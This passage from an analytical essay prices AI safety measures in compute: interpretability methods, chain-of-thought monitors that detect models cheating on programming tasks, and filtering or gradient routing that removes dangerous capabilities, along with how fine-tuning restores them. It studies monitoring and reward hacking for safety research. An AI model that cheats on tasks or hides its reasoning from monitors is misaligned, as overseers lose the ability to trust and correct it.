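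Gao and colleagues proposed this unit because the usual one overstates how well autoencoders perform. Earlier work compared the rise in loss caused by the autoencoder with the rise from setting all the activations to zero, which wrecks the model. On that scale, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. Both figures can be right. For example, if zeroing the activations raises the loss from 2 to 12, an autoencoder that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18, 9% above the original. On a loss curve with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, training a model to a loss of 2 takes 5.6 times as much compute as training one to 2.18.

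Researchers can run the autoencoder alongside GPT-4 without changing the model, so users still get the original model's answers and nobody gives up the 90%. The compute spent on safety is whatever it takes to train and run the autoencoder. The 10% measures how incomplete the autoencoder's reconstruction of that layer is. Anyone who searched the latents for signs of deception could miss whatever the reconstruction leaves out, and couldn't tell from the loss what that is.

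A more complete reconstruction isn't necessarily easier to understand. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time and still have no useful structure. Raising k also made the latents harder to explain as responses to particular word patterns.

So the team measured the benefit separately. They checked whether single latents matched 61 features they expected to find, such as sentiment or the language of a text. They also tested whether simple word patterns could predict when a latent was active, and whether switching off one latent affected only a few output tokens. Autoencoders with more latents generally did better on these tests. However, much of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a far smaller model, so it doesn't show how much understanding came with the 10% figure for GPT-4.

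The figure may also be worse for larger models. At the same k, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

### Models with few connections

Developers can train a model to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling it afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights (the strengths of the connections between its parts) to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and in their sparsest models only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections for a person to trace.

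The models learned to write Python code. To measure interpretability, the team created 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task to a fixed standard when everything else was frozen at its average activation. They counted the connections in each circuit and averaged the counts over the tasks.

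At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense one. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. This is a tax multiple in the usual sense, and unlike the figure for GPT-4's autoencoder, it measures extra compute that developers would actually have to use.

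Gao and colleagues did measure the benefit here, which allows a rough estimate of the compute needed to halve circuit size. A 16-fold reduction is four halvings, and the fourth roots of 100 and 1,000 are 3.2 and 5.6, so each halving would take about three to six times the compute. The estimate is rough because the 16-fold figure compares two particular models, while the range of 100 to 1,000 is a general estimate. The team also warns that settings differed between many of its experiments.

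More compute doesn't reliably make circuits smaller, either. Training on more tokens improved the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger. As a second measure of interpretability, the team tested how well circuits worked when each activation could take only two values, because an explanation of a neuron that is simply on or off doesn't have to account for how strongly it is active. With the total number of parameters held constant, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but made them work less well under this restriction.

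*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* offers a third measure, the share of individual weights that people can explain. This 2026 study found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed its tests, a far larger fraction than in dense models. It also treats weights of zero as trivially interpretable. The share of nonzero weights that pass is more informative than the share of all weights, because if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, counting the zeros would give a score of 99.9% even if people could explain none of the nonzero weights.

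The published compute gap between sparse and dense models is a single range, so it doesn't show whether the gap shrinks with size. Gao and colleagues found that making a sparse model wider, while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, made it both more capable and easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) takes this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. This doesn't mean the compute gap shrinks, because the wider model takes more compute, and a dense model would have improved with the extra compute too. To find the trend, we would need loss curves for sparse and dense models over the same range of compute. The team also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

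Hardware explains part of the gap. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros don't fit that pattern. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Software that skipped the zeros could therefore do a sixteenth of the operations and still take just as long. Training also includes a step that multiplies two dense matrices, even though the model keeps only a few of the results. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones.

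For this reason, they don't propose building leading models this way. They suggest, among other things, a series of sparse models for research, with capabilities up to GPT-3's. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so a sparse equivalent would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if sparse models still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Today's better training methods would reduce that.

Studying a sparse model might still help explain dense ones. In one sparse model, the team found that a circuit for closing nested lists averaged over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list with the wrong brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar capability. If findings carry over like this, developers could train one sparse model and apply what they learn to many dense ones. The 100- to 1,000-fold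 increase in compute would then apply only to the sparse research model.

### A layer of named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, report a much smaller cost for a different design. They work for Guide Labs, the company that built the model they describe, Steerling-8B. Just before the model predicts a token, an added module splits its activations h into three parts:

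h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known part is a weighted sum of concepts from a library of more than 33,000, all with human-readable labels. The unknown part uses concepts that the model learned without labels, and the remainder is what neither part captures. Because the final calculation is linear, the score of every possible next token is the exact sum of contributions from the three parts.

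To measure the module's compute overhead, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it on the same data, over three orders of magnitude of compute. They tested both ordinary models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. They describe the overhead as a small offset in the exponents of the scaling laws that stays fixed as scale increases.

But when the exponents differ by a fixed amount, the compute-equivalent gain from the module grows with scale. For the ordinary models, the fitted exponent of loss was 0.060 without the module and 0.070 with it. To match a model with the module trained on compute C, a model without it therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.070/0.060). As C increases by three orders of magnitude, the gain rises by a factor of 3.2. For the diffusion models, with exponents of 0.053 and 0.072, it rises by a factor of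 about 12. The exponents don't show how large the gain was at the start, which also depends on the heights of the two curves.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to the smallest models, whose performance suffers because the library of concepts is a fixed size. They don't claim that the module will eventually make models better, although the curves imply this if taken literally. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B, and it would make up less than 1% in the largest models. The tax probably fell over the tested range, but it would stop falling once the module's share became negligible.

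The evidence at full size is weaker. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, but those models differ from it in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect. A curve fitted to the small models with the module predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. At an exponent of 0.072, that gap corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute, or more if the curve has flattened by that scale. An error that large could easily mask a modest increase in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

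The training compute figure also leaves out the compute used to label over a trillion tokens with concepts. If the labelling model had a billion parameters, processing that much text would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or nearly 3% of Steerling-8B's training compute.

Madsen and colleagues measured the benefit on the same models as the cost, using four scores:

- how accurately the module detects known concepts in a text
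- how independent the known and unknown parts are
- how much of each prediction comes from the concepts instead of the remainder
- how well the words that a concept promotes match its label, as rated by a language model from 1 to 5

All four improved with compute. In Steerling-8B, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the prediction scores, and the average rating for matching words was 3.77. The 87.6% includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior people can understand.

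These scores also don't exist for a model without the module, so they show how interpretability changes as models with the module grow, but not how much the module contributed. The four scores improve at different rates with compute. For a given amount of compute, larger models were better at detecting and separating concepts, while models trained on more text were better at matching words to labels.

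### Reasoning that a monitor can read

A second model, called a monitor, can read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behavior. In one type of test, researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. In another, they check whether the monitor can predict that a model cheated on a programming task.

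Larger models do more computation per token, so they may be able to do more of their thinking without writing it down. To test this, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute spanning two orders of magnitude, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same problems. It ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort and compared the models' monitorability at equal capability, with capability measured by the average pass rate on science, mathematics and programming tests.

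A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. It also used more inference compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax", but also uses the term for a small loss of capability. These invented numbers show how both can describe the same choice:

| Option | Inference compute | Tests passed | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
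| Large model, brief reasoning | 1 | 60% | 0.5 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 3 | 63% | 0.6 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 3 | 60% | 0.7 |

How much a developer gives up by using the small model depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Compared with the first option, the small model uses three times as much inference compute and scores 0.2 higher on monitorability. Compared with the second, it scores 3 points lower on capability and only 0.1 higher on monitorability.

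A monitor that reads all of the small model's longer reasoning adds to the compute required. Suppose that the small model has a tenth of the large model's parameters and writes 30 times as many tokens, so it uses three times as much compute. If the monitor is the same size as the small model, reading the tokens takes about as much compute as writing them. The total is then 6 times the compute the large model uses to write its brief reasoning. With the same monitor, the large model's total is only 1.1 in the same units, so including the monitor raises the ratio between the two from 3 to about 5.5.

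The small model also takes less compute to train, which can offset the extra compute it uses to answer. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model with a tenth of the parameters takes a hundredth of the training compute, so a developer who trained only the small model would save nearly all of the large model's training compute, C. If the large model's answers would take compute I over its lifetime, the small model's answers would take an extra 2I, not counting the monitor. The small model therefore takes less compute overall as long as I is below about half of C. A developer who needs the large model anyway saves nothing on training.

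OpenAI describes this trade as an alternative to running a large model at low effort. If the job needs the large model's best work, a smaller one may not match it however long it reasons, in which case the tax in inference compute is infinite. OpenAI didn't consider the longer wait for an answer, which could also rule out the trade. The size of the trade is uncertain too, because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them was well off the trend in monitorability.

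Swapping models is one way to improve monitorability. Another is to ask the model a follow-up question about its answer and read its reasoning about that question, which helped especially when the original reasoning was brief. This uses extra compute only on the answers that somebody wants to examine. Letting the monitor reason for longer also helped, and helped more when it could read the chain of thought.

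*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a later approach, a post-training method that trains models to write chains of thought that keep the information a monitor might need about the output. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that earlier training had deliberately degraded, and on three benchmarks it helped monitors predict the behavior of models that had not been degraded. If such training can replace longer reasoning, developers would spend the extra compute once, during training, instead of on every answer.

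### From a cost to a price

OpenAI has since released much of its test suite and added monitorability results to the published documentation of several models, including GPT-5.4 thinking. Developers can therefore track monitorability across models and compare it with the compute it requires, although a one-point increase still doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in safety.

The chart comparing OpenAI's models uses a score called g-mean², which in its standard form is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 70% scores 0.63, the same as one that catches 70% and clears 90%. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, the first monitor raises about 300 false alarms per 1,000 answers and the second about 100. The safer choice depends on how many alarms people can check and how much harm a missed case would do.

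The value of a better score also depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose that longer reasoning raises the share of bad answers caught from 70% to 90%. The developer then catches one more bad answer for every 5,000 answers if one in 1,000 is bad, but only one more for every 5 million if one in a million is bad. Since the extra compute per answer is the same, each additional catch takes 1,000 times as much compute in the second case.

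Measures of interpretability are even further from measuring harm prevented. A circuit with a sixteenth as many connections is easier to trace, but somebody still has to trace it and find a problem that matters. Researchers interpreted three circuits in the sparse models by hand, which took roughly a researcher-day per circuit, and the failure they predicted was a misplaced bracket. Even if we knew the exact compute multiple, we would still need to know how many serious failures people find in the sparse model that they would have missed in a dense one.

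## Measuring the removal of a dangerous capability

Some safety measures work by making a model worse at something dangerous, such as designing a pathogen. The benefit is a loss of capability, so researchers can measure it in training compute, just as they measure the unwanted loss of other capabilities. They call the knowledge they want to remove the "forget domain" and the knowledge they want to keep the "retain domain". A good intervention makes a model much worse in the forget domain but hardly any worse in the retain domain.

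### Two readings against one baseline

Researchers train a set of ordinary models on unfiltered text and fit a baseline curve to their loss in each domain. If the altered model used training compute C, and the baseline curve reaches the same loss at compute C_b, two numbers express the result:

compute slowdown = C / C_b

compute ratio = C_b / C

If the slowdown is 10, the altered model predicts text from that domain only as well as an ordinary model trained with a tenth of the compute, and the compute ratio is 0.1. The compute ratio is a compute-equivalent gain, usually below 1. A large slowdown in the forget domain is the intended effect, while any slowdown above 1 in the retain domain is unwanted damage.

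The forget figure means little without the retain figure, because a developer who trained a model with a tenth of the compute would get a slowdown of 10 in every domain, not just the dangerous one.

### Filtering medical text

Data filtering removes unwanted text before a model can learn from it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their other knowledge, including biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous capability because the models they could train were too small to show one.

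Filters usually delete whole documents, but medical text is scattered. About 77% of the documents in the training data contained at least one medical token, and only about half of the tokens in the documents that a document filter picked out were medical. Deleting whole documents therefore leaves a lot of medical text in place and removes a lot of harmless text.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. To find the medical tokens, they took a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B and picked out the latents that respond to medical concepts. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these latents, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels.

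They then filtered in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

The team trained compute-optimal models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token removal slowed learning of medicine by a factor of over 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. We can translate these figures into model sizes, because compute-optimal training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. The document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 22 million.

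The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the baseline curve down to about an eighth of that model's compute. The largest token-filtered model did worse on medical text than the smallest ordinary model, which used about 1/900 as much compute. This gives a more cautious estimate, a lower bound of about 900, which is still 30 times the figure for document filtering.

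Rathi and Radford report the effect on the capabilities they wanted to keep as losses and test scores instead of as a slowdown. They trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed from 3% to 50% of tokens. At any given loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text than document filtering. On multiple-choice tests, token filtering slightly lowered the largest model's biology scores and had no visible effect on its scores in other sciences or non-science subjects.

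These results suggest that removal does little damage to the capabilities the model should retain, but they don't measure that damage precisely. On a loss curve with an exponent of 0.05, a retain slowdown of 1.5 raises the loss by only 2%, which multiple-choice tests of a 1.8-billion-parameter model could easily miss. The published multiple therefore covers only the benefit of removal.

The filter also uses compute. Labelling a token takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training on it. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, labelling adds 4% to the training compute if the classifier's stated size of 224 million parameters covers both of its networks, or 8% if it covers only one. The percentage is smaller for larger models, as long as the same classifier is good enough for them.

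### Confining biology to removable parameters

A data filter only works on correctly labelled text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents selective gradient masking, which aims to reduce the damage from labelling errors by having the model learn the unwanted knowledge in parameters that can later be deleted. The method is a version of gradient routing, an earlier technique that controls which parameters learn from which text.

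They trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology articles, 3.7% of the text, as the forget domain. In every layer, they reserved a small share of the parameters for biology: 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens. The model then treated three kinds of text differently:

- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model made predictions, but only the reserved parameters learned from them.
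- On a tenth of the other articles, the team switched the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, training proceeded as usual.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. For comparison, they trained one model with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and one with a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

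Shilov and colleagues express the results as a compute penalty, the percentage of the baseline's training compute that the altered model's loss is no longer worth. A penalty of 99% is a compute ratio of 0.01 and a slowdown of 100. Converted in this way, their results are:

| Method | Biology (forget) | Related fields (retain) | General knowledge (retain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 100 | 1.6 | 1.06 |
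| Weak filter | 20 to 25 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Strict filter | 20 to 25 | 3.0 | 0.87 |

The drawback of removing biology depends heavily on what else the developer wants to keep. Gradient masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by only 6% (5% in one passage of the paper), but it slowed the learning of medicine, chemistry and environmental science by a factor of 1.6. The second figure would matter far more to a developer of a medical assistant.

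Both filters improved the model's general knowledge because the team kept the amount of training fixed, so a larger share of the filtered models' training was on general articles. Masking loses about 15% of the compute relative to the weak filter, compared with 6% relative to an unfiltered model.

The small differences are also uncertain. Removing 3.7% of the text leaves room for about 4% more of everything else, yet the weak filter's gain in general knowledge was worth 10% more compute. The rest could come from capacity the model no longer used for biology, or from error in the baseline curve, which the team fitted to only four models. An error of a few percentage points could erase or double the 6% difference, but it would hardly affect the biology column.

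At the other end of the scale, a penalty that rounds to 99% could mean anything from a 67-fold to a 200-fold slowdown. A 100-fold slowdown is again beyond the measured part of the curve, because the smallest of the four baseline models had about 1/56 of the largest one's compute.

Shilov and colleagues describe the 6% as the compute used by the masking operations. But they calculated it from the model's final loss, so it measures the lost capability in units of compute. Any compute used for extra operations would be additional.

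### Modules that a developer can switch off

Hospitals and biosecurity laboratories may need knowledge that a developer wants to withhold from everyone else. Filtering can serve both groups only if the developer trains a separate model for each combination of capabilities. Gradient masking could in principle produce both versions in one run, but in the main Wikipedia experiment, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. A looser setting reduced the penalty to 30% but made the later removal weaker.

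*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for removing dangerous capabilities from a model. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive domain to every layer of the model. Training on text from a sensitive domain always updates the matching module but only sometimes updates the model's shared core. Switching off a module after training removes most of what the model learned about that domain.

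Their compute ratio uses the training history of a single baseline model. Write L(s) for the baseline's loss in a domain after s training steps, and L⁻¹ for the inverse, which gives the number of steps at which the baseline had a given loss. If ℓ is the altered model's final loss and ℓ_BL the baseline's, then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ_BL)

Each step of a given model takes the same compute, so a ratio of steps is also a ratio of compute. The team fits the curve L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α) to about 100 measurements per run. They use the same fitted curve for the baseline's final loss, so errors in the fit tend to cancel.

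The first test of GRAM used two million computer-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. A 26-million-parameter model had modules for four of the topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. With only the alien module on, the compute ratio was 0.99 for stories about aliens and 0.61 for stories about deadlines. An ordinary model trained with the deadline stories filtered out had a ratio of 0.65 for those stories. For the 44 core topics, the ratio was 0.94 with GRAM and 0.96 with filtering.

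When a prompt described a boy woken by a strange whirring outside his house, the model with the alien module continued the story with a small glowing alien, while the model without it continued with tiny robots working in the fields.

The ratio of 0.61 is lower than average. These are the averages over all four topics and all combinations of modules, including two methods that Roland and colleagues used for comparison:

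| Method | Core topics | Retained topics | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| MaxEnt (makes a finished model uncertain about the forgotten topics) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix (separate modules with no large shared core) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Measuring both the forgotten and the core topics distinguishes selective forgetting from poor learning overall. DEMix has by far the lowest ratio for the forgotten topics, a slowdown of about 4, but its slowdown on the core topics is also about 4, so it learned both poorly.

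GRAM has a setting that controls how often the core learns from the sensitive text. When the core never did, the ratio was 0.90 for core topics and 0.69 for forgotten ones. When it always did, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.89. Letting the core learn from everything therefore reduced the unwanted slowdown on core topics from 1.11 to 1.03, but it also reduced the intended slowdown on forgotten topics from 1.45 to 1.12.

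For a more realistic test, the team trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each domain made up only 0.25% of the training text. GRAM roughly matched the filtered models in all three columns with a single training run. Filtering took five runs, one for each combination the team tested.

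### Why the slowdown grows with scale

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a roughly 10,000-fold range in training compute. The ratio for the core stayed close to that of an ordinary model, while the ratio for forgotten domains fell as the models grew, under both GRAM and filtering. The results at the two largest sizes each come from a single run. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in medicine, where the slowdown increased with model size for both token and document filtering.

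The trend follows from the slopes of the loss curves, as the widening gap between the LSTM and the Transformer did. Suppose that neither curve has a floor, and that in the forget domain an ordinary model's loss is A · C^(−a) and a filtered model's is B · C^(−b). Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ordinary model's compute gives

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

If the filtered model's exponent b is smaller than the unfiltered model's exponent a, the slowdown grows with compute. For example, if a = 0.05 and b = 0.03, the slowdown grows as C^0.4, so 100 times the compute makes it 6.3 times as large. If b is zero, the filtered model has stopped improving in the forget domain, and the slowdown grows in proportion to compute.

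Roland and colleagues suggest that the exponents differ because a small model is still learning grammar and common words, which it can pick up from any text, so losing the virology papers has little effect on it. A larger model has already learned those things, so more of its further progress in virology has to come from text about virology.

Filtered models still become more capable in the forget domain as compute increases, even when the slowdown grows. In the example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.03, using 100 times the compute makes the slowdown 6.3 times as large, so the model's knowledge of the domain is worth 16 times as much compute as before. Filtering delays the capability by a growing factor, but enough compute will still produce it as long as b is above zero.

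If the slowdowns from the medical experiment applied to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a slowdown of 30 would leave it with about as much knowledge of the forget domain as an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-3. A slowdown of 7,000 would reduce the equivalent to about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 200 times less than GPT-3. Whether either amount is low enough depends on how much compute an ordinary model needs before it becomes dangerous in that domain.

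### How 1.6 and 7,000 can both be successes

A compute ratio of 0.61 is a slowdown of about 1.6, far smaller than 7,000, but GRAM still removed the deadline stories at least as thoroughly as leaving them out of the training data did. No method can be expected to remove more than that. The slowdown is small because a model that has never read a story about a deadline can learn most of what it needs to predict one from children's stories on the other 47 topics, which have the same vocabulary, characters and plots.

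Medical papers are full of words and facts that appear almost nowhere else, so a model that hasn't been trained on medical text does much worse on them. The power law then magnifies this difference in loss when converting it to a compute slowdown. With an exponent of 0.05, a loss about 2.5% higher corresponds to a 1.6-fold slowdown, and a loss about 56% higher corresponds to a 7,000-fold slowdown.

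The test text may matter as much as the subject. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from their medical test set, so their loss mainly reflects the medical words. Roland and colleagues averaged the loss over whole texts. This could dilute the effect considerably, because in their own examples switching off a module sharply raised the loss on words such as "fission" and "viral" but barely changed it on ordinary words and grammar.

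Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the tokens in a text are specialised, and that filtering raises a model's loss by 50% on those tokens and leaves it unchanged on the rest. At an exponent of 0.05, the slowdown measured on the specialised tokens is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If both kinds of token had the same loss before filtering, the average loss over the whole text rises by only 10%, and the slowdown measured for the same model is about 7.

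The baselines also differ. Rathi and Radford compare a filtered model with smaller models that finished their training, while the GRAM ratio uses a model of the same size partway through its training. A large model stopped early needs more compute to reach a modest loss than a smaller model trained to completion, so the GRAM baseline gives a smaller slowdown. Slowdowns from different experiments therefore shouldn't be ranked against each other. A forget slowdown is best compared with that of a model trained on perfectly filtered data and tested in the same way.

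### What it takes to regain the capability

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further and may restore the capability the developer removed. The slowdown is a poor predictor of how much training that takes.

Unlearning methods show the gap most clearly. These methods are meant to erase knowledge from a model after ordinary training. One of the best known, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's activations on text about the subject to be forgotten. When Rathi and Radford applied RMU to their largest model, its loss on medical text was 10.7, about three times that of the token-filtered model. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of about 11.5. Reading RMU's slowdown off the baseline curve would give a figure far larger than 7,000.

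RMU was the easiest of the methods to reverse because it had hidden the knowledge without removing most of it. Restoring the baseline's loss took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

The Wikipedia experiment gave similar results:

| Method | Slowdown in biology | Biology text needed to regain baseline loss |
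|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 100 | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 20 to 25 | 92 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 20 to 25 | 85 million tokens |
| RMU | Not given | 13 million tokens |

Gradient masking had at least four times the slowdown of either filter, but was no harder to reverse than the strict filter. Shilov and colleagues also noticed that the masked model at first regained some of its biology knowledge faster than a comparable model trained with the weak filter, and they suggest that part of the knowledge had been erased only superficially.

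The recovery figures also show that a slowdown of 100 is a poor guide to how much training it takes to regain the capability. The slowdown means that the model's grasp of biology matches what ordinary training would achieve with 1% of the compute. Yet recovery took 92 million tokens, only 2.5% of the text the model was originally trained on, because it had kept its English and general knowledge and needed to relearn only biology. That is still a lot of text for biology alone, about two thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data.

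Text on a truly dangerous subject may be harder to get than compute, so it's worth reporting how much of each it takes to recover the capability. It also helps to report these amounts as a share of pretraining, because the trend with model size depends on the unit. In the medical experiments, larger models needed less text relative to their pretraining compute to recover. Roland and colleagues instead gave every model the same small budget of about half a million tokens per domain, and found that larger models recovered less.

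Those findings are compatible. Half a million tokens is about a fifth of the text on each sensitive domain that the 50-million-parameter model would normally have seen, but about 0.2% of what the 5-billion-parameter model would have seen. Some of the apparent gain in robustness therefore comes from keeping the token budget fixed as the models grew. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to partly recover the capability if given much more text or compute.

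The slowdown is more relevant for people who can only use a model through a company's website or programming interface, since they usually can't retrain it so freely. But they can put information into the prompt. Rathi and Radford expect that a filtered model could still use dangerous material that a user supplies or that it finds with a search tool, and so do Shilov and colleagues. Neither a slowdown nor a recovery cost measures this ability.

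### Loss, proxies and missed text

All of these slowdowns are calculated from cross-entropy loss, which can overstate how much a model has forgotten. If a model has learned never to write a certain word, it gives that word a tiny probability, and its loss is very high whenever the word appears, even if its knowledge of the subject is intact. A token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting how readily the altered model produces each token before measuring its loss. They also checked that the extra loss was spread over many biology tokens rather than concentrated in a few.

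Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours their masking method, since masking acts directly on the loss for medical tokens. They therefore also tested the largest models on medical questions. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers to consumer health questions by a factor of 10 to 20. In one incorrect answer, a filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism.

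Token and document filtering both reduced scores to around chance on a multiple-choice test from Indian medical entrance exams, so a 30-fold slowdown and a 7,000-fold slowdown look the same on it. An ordinary model of this size knows so little medicine that even a modest slowdown brings its score down to about chance, which wouldn't be true of a much stronger model.

Medicine and Wikipedia biology are also easier to remove than the knowledge developers worry about, because they are large subjects with a distinctive vocabulary. Shilov and colleagues note that their forget domain probably made up a larger share of the text than dangerous material does in practice. Making a vaccine also requires some of the same knowledge as making a weapon, and where the two can't be separated, a large forget slowdown will come with a large retain slowdown.

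The labels were also good, because Rathi and Radford had help from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer at the frontier doesn't have that help. When they deliberately corrupted some of the labels, the slowdown fell steeply with the first few errors and then levelled off. A small drop in accuracy therefore reduces the slowdown most when the filter is nearly perfect.

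Researchers disagree about whether missed text becomes more or less of a problem as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models got larger. If dangerous text behaves the same way, a filter that misses a fixed share of it will let through more than enough to influence a large model. Rathi and Radford suggest that the slowdown from filtering might grow with model size up to a point and then shrink, once models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. They found no such reversal in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, even though their classifier disagreed with 11% of the reference labels.

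Gradient routing offers some protection against unlabelled text. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those parameters too, so deleting them removes most of what the model learned from it. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on about one million tokens of it. The share of the unlabelled text's effect that remained after deletion fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

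Roland and colleagues ran a similar test at 400 million parameters, with labels for only half of the training text. The compute ratio for the sensitive domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, or slowdowns of 1.7x and 1.2x. The ratio for the core was 0.96 with GRAM, slightly worse than the 0.99 with filtering. With complete labels, GRAM only matches filtering, so its advantage in removal depends on how much dangerous text is unlabeled.

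## Pricing a gain in safety itself

Removing a dangerous capability is the easiest safety benefit to express as an amount of training compute, because researchers know how capability grows with compute. Gains in honesty, resistance to manipulation and freedom from bias are harder to express this way. Such a gain has a compute equivalent only if there is a baseline curve showing how that property changes with compute, and the property improves as compute increases.

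### Rising, flat and falling curves

Suppose that a safety measure raises a model's score on a safety test by d points, and that each tenfold increase in training compute raises the score of ordinary models by m points. On a straight line, the formula for capability gains then becomes

CEG = 10^(d/m)

The table describes four curves with invented numbers. In each case, the safety measure raises the score of a model trained with compute C from 40% to 50%.

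| Baseline curve | Score at C | Score at 10C | Score at 100C | Compute an ordinary model needs for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 40% | 45% | 50% | 100C |
| Almost flat | 40% | 40.5% | 41% | 10²⁰ C |
| Flat | 40% | 40% | 40% | No amount is enough |
| Falling | 40% | 35% | 30% | No larger amount is enough |

The safety measure produces the same improvement in all four rows. As the curve flattens, the compute-equivalent gain grows without limit, but only because scaling becomes a worse way to get that improvement. An almost flat curve is also hard to tell from a flat or falling one. If the measured slope is 0.5 points with an error of 1 point either way, the gain could be about 5 million, or it could be undefined because scaling would never produce the improvement.

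On the falling curve, the formula gives a gain of 0.01, which is below 1 even though the measure improved safety. If the trend holds at lower compute, an ordinary model with a hundredth of the compute would score 50%, so the safety measure achieves what a developer could otherwise get only by using a much weaker model. The compute slowdown uses a falling curve in the same way. But calling 0.01 a compute-equivalent gain is misleading, because nobody can match the measure by training a larger model.

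### What the figures for InstructGPT and WebGPT mean

The 2023 survey of capability enhancements reports a compute-equivalent gain for InstructGPT of more than 3,900 on human preference, more than 130 on three benchmarks, and little or none on many others.

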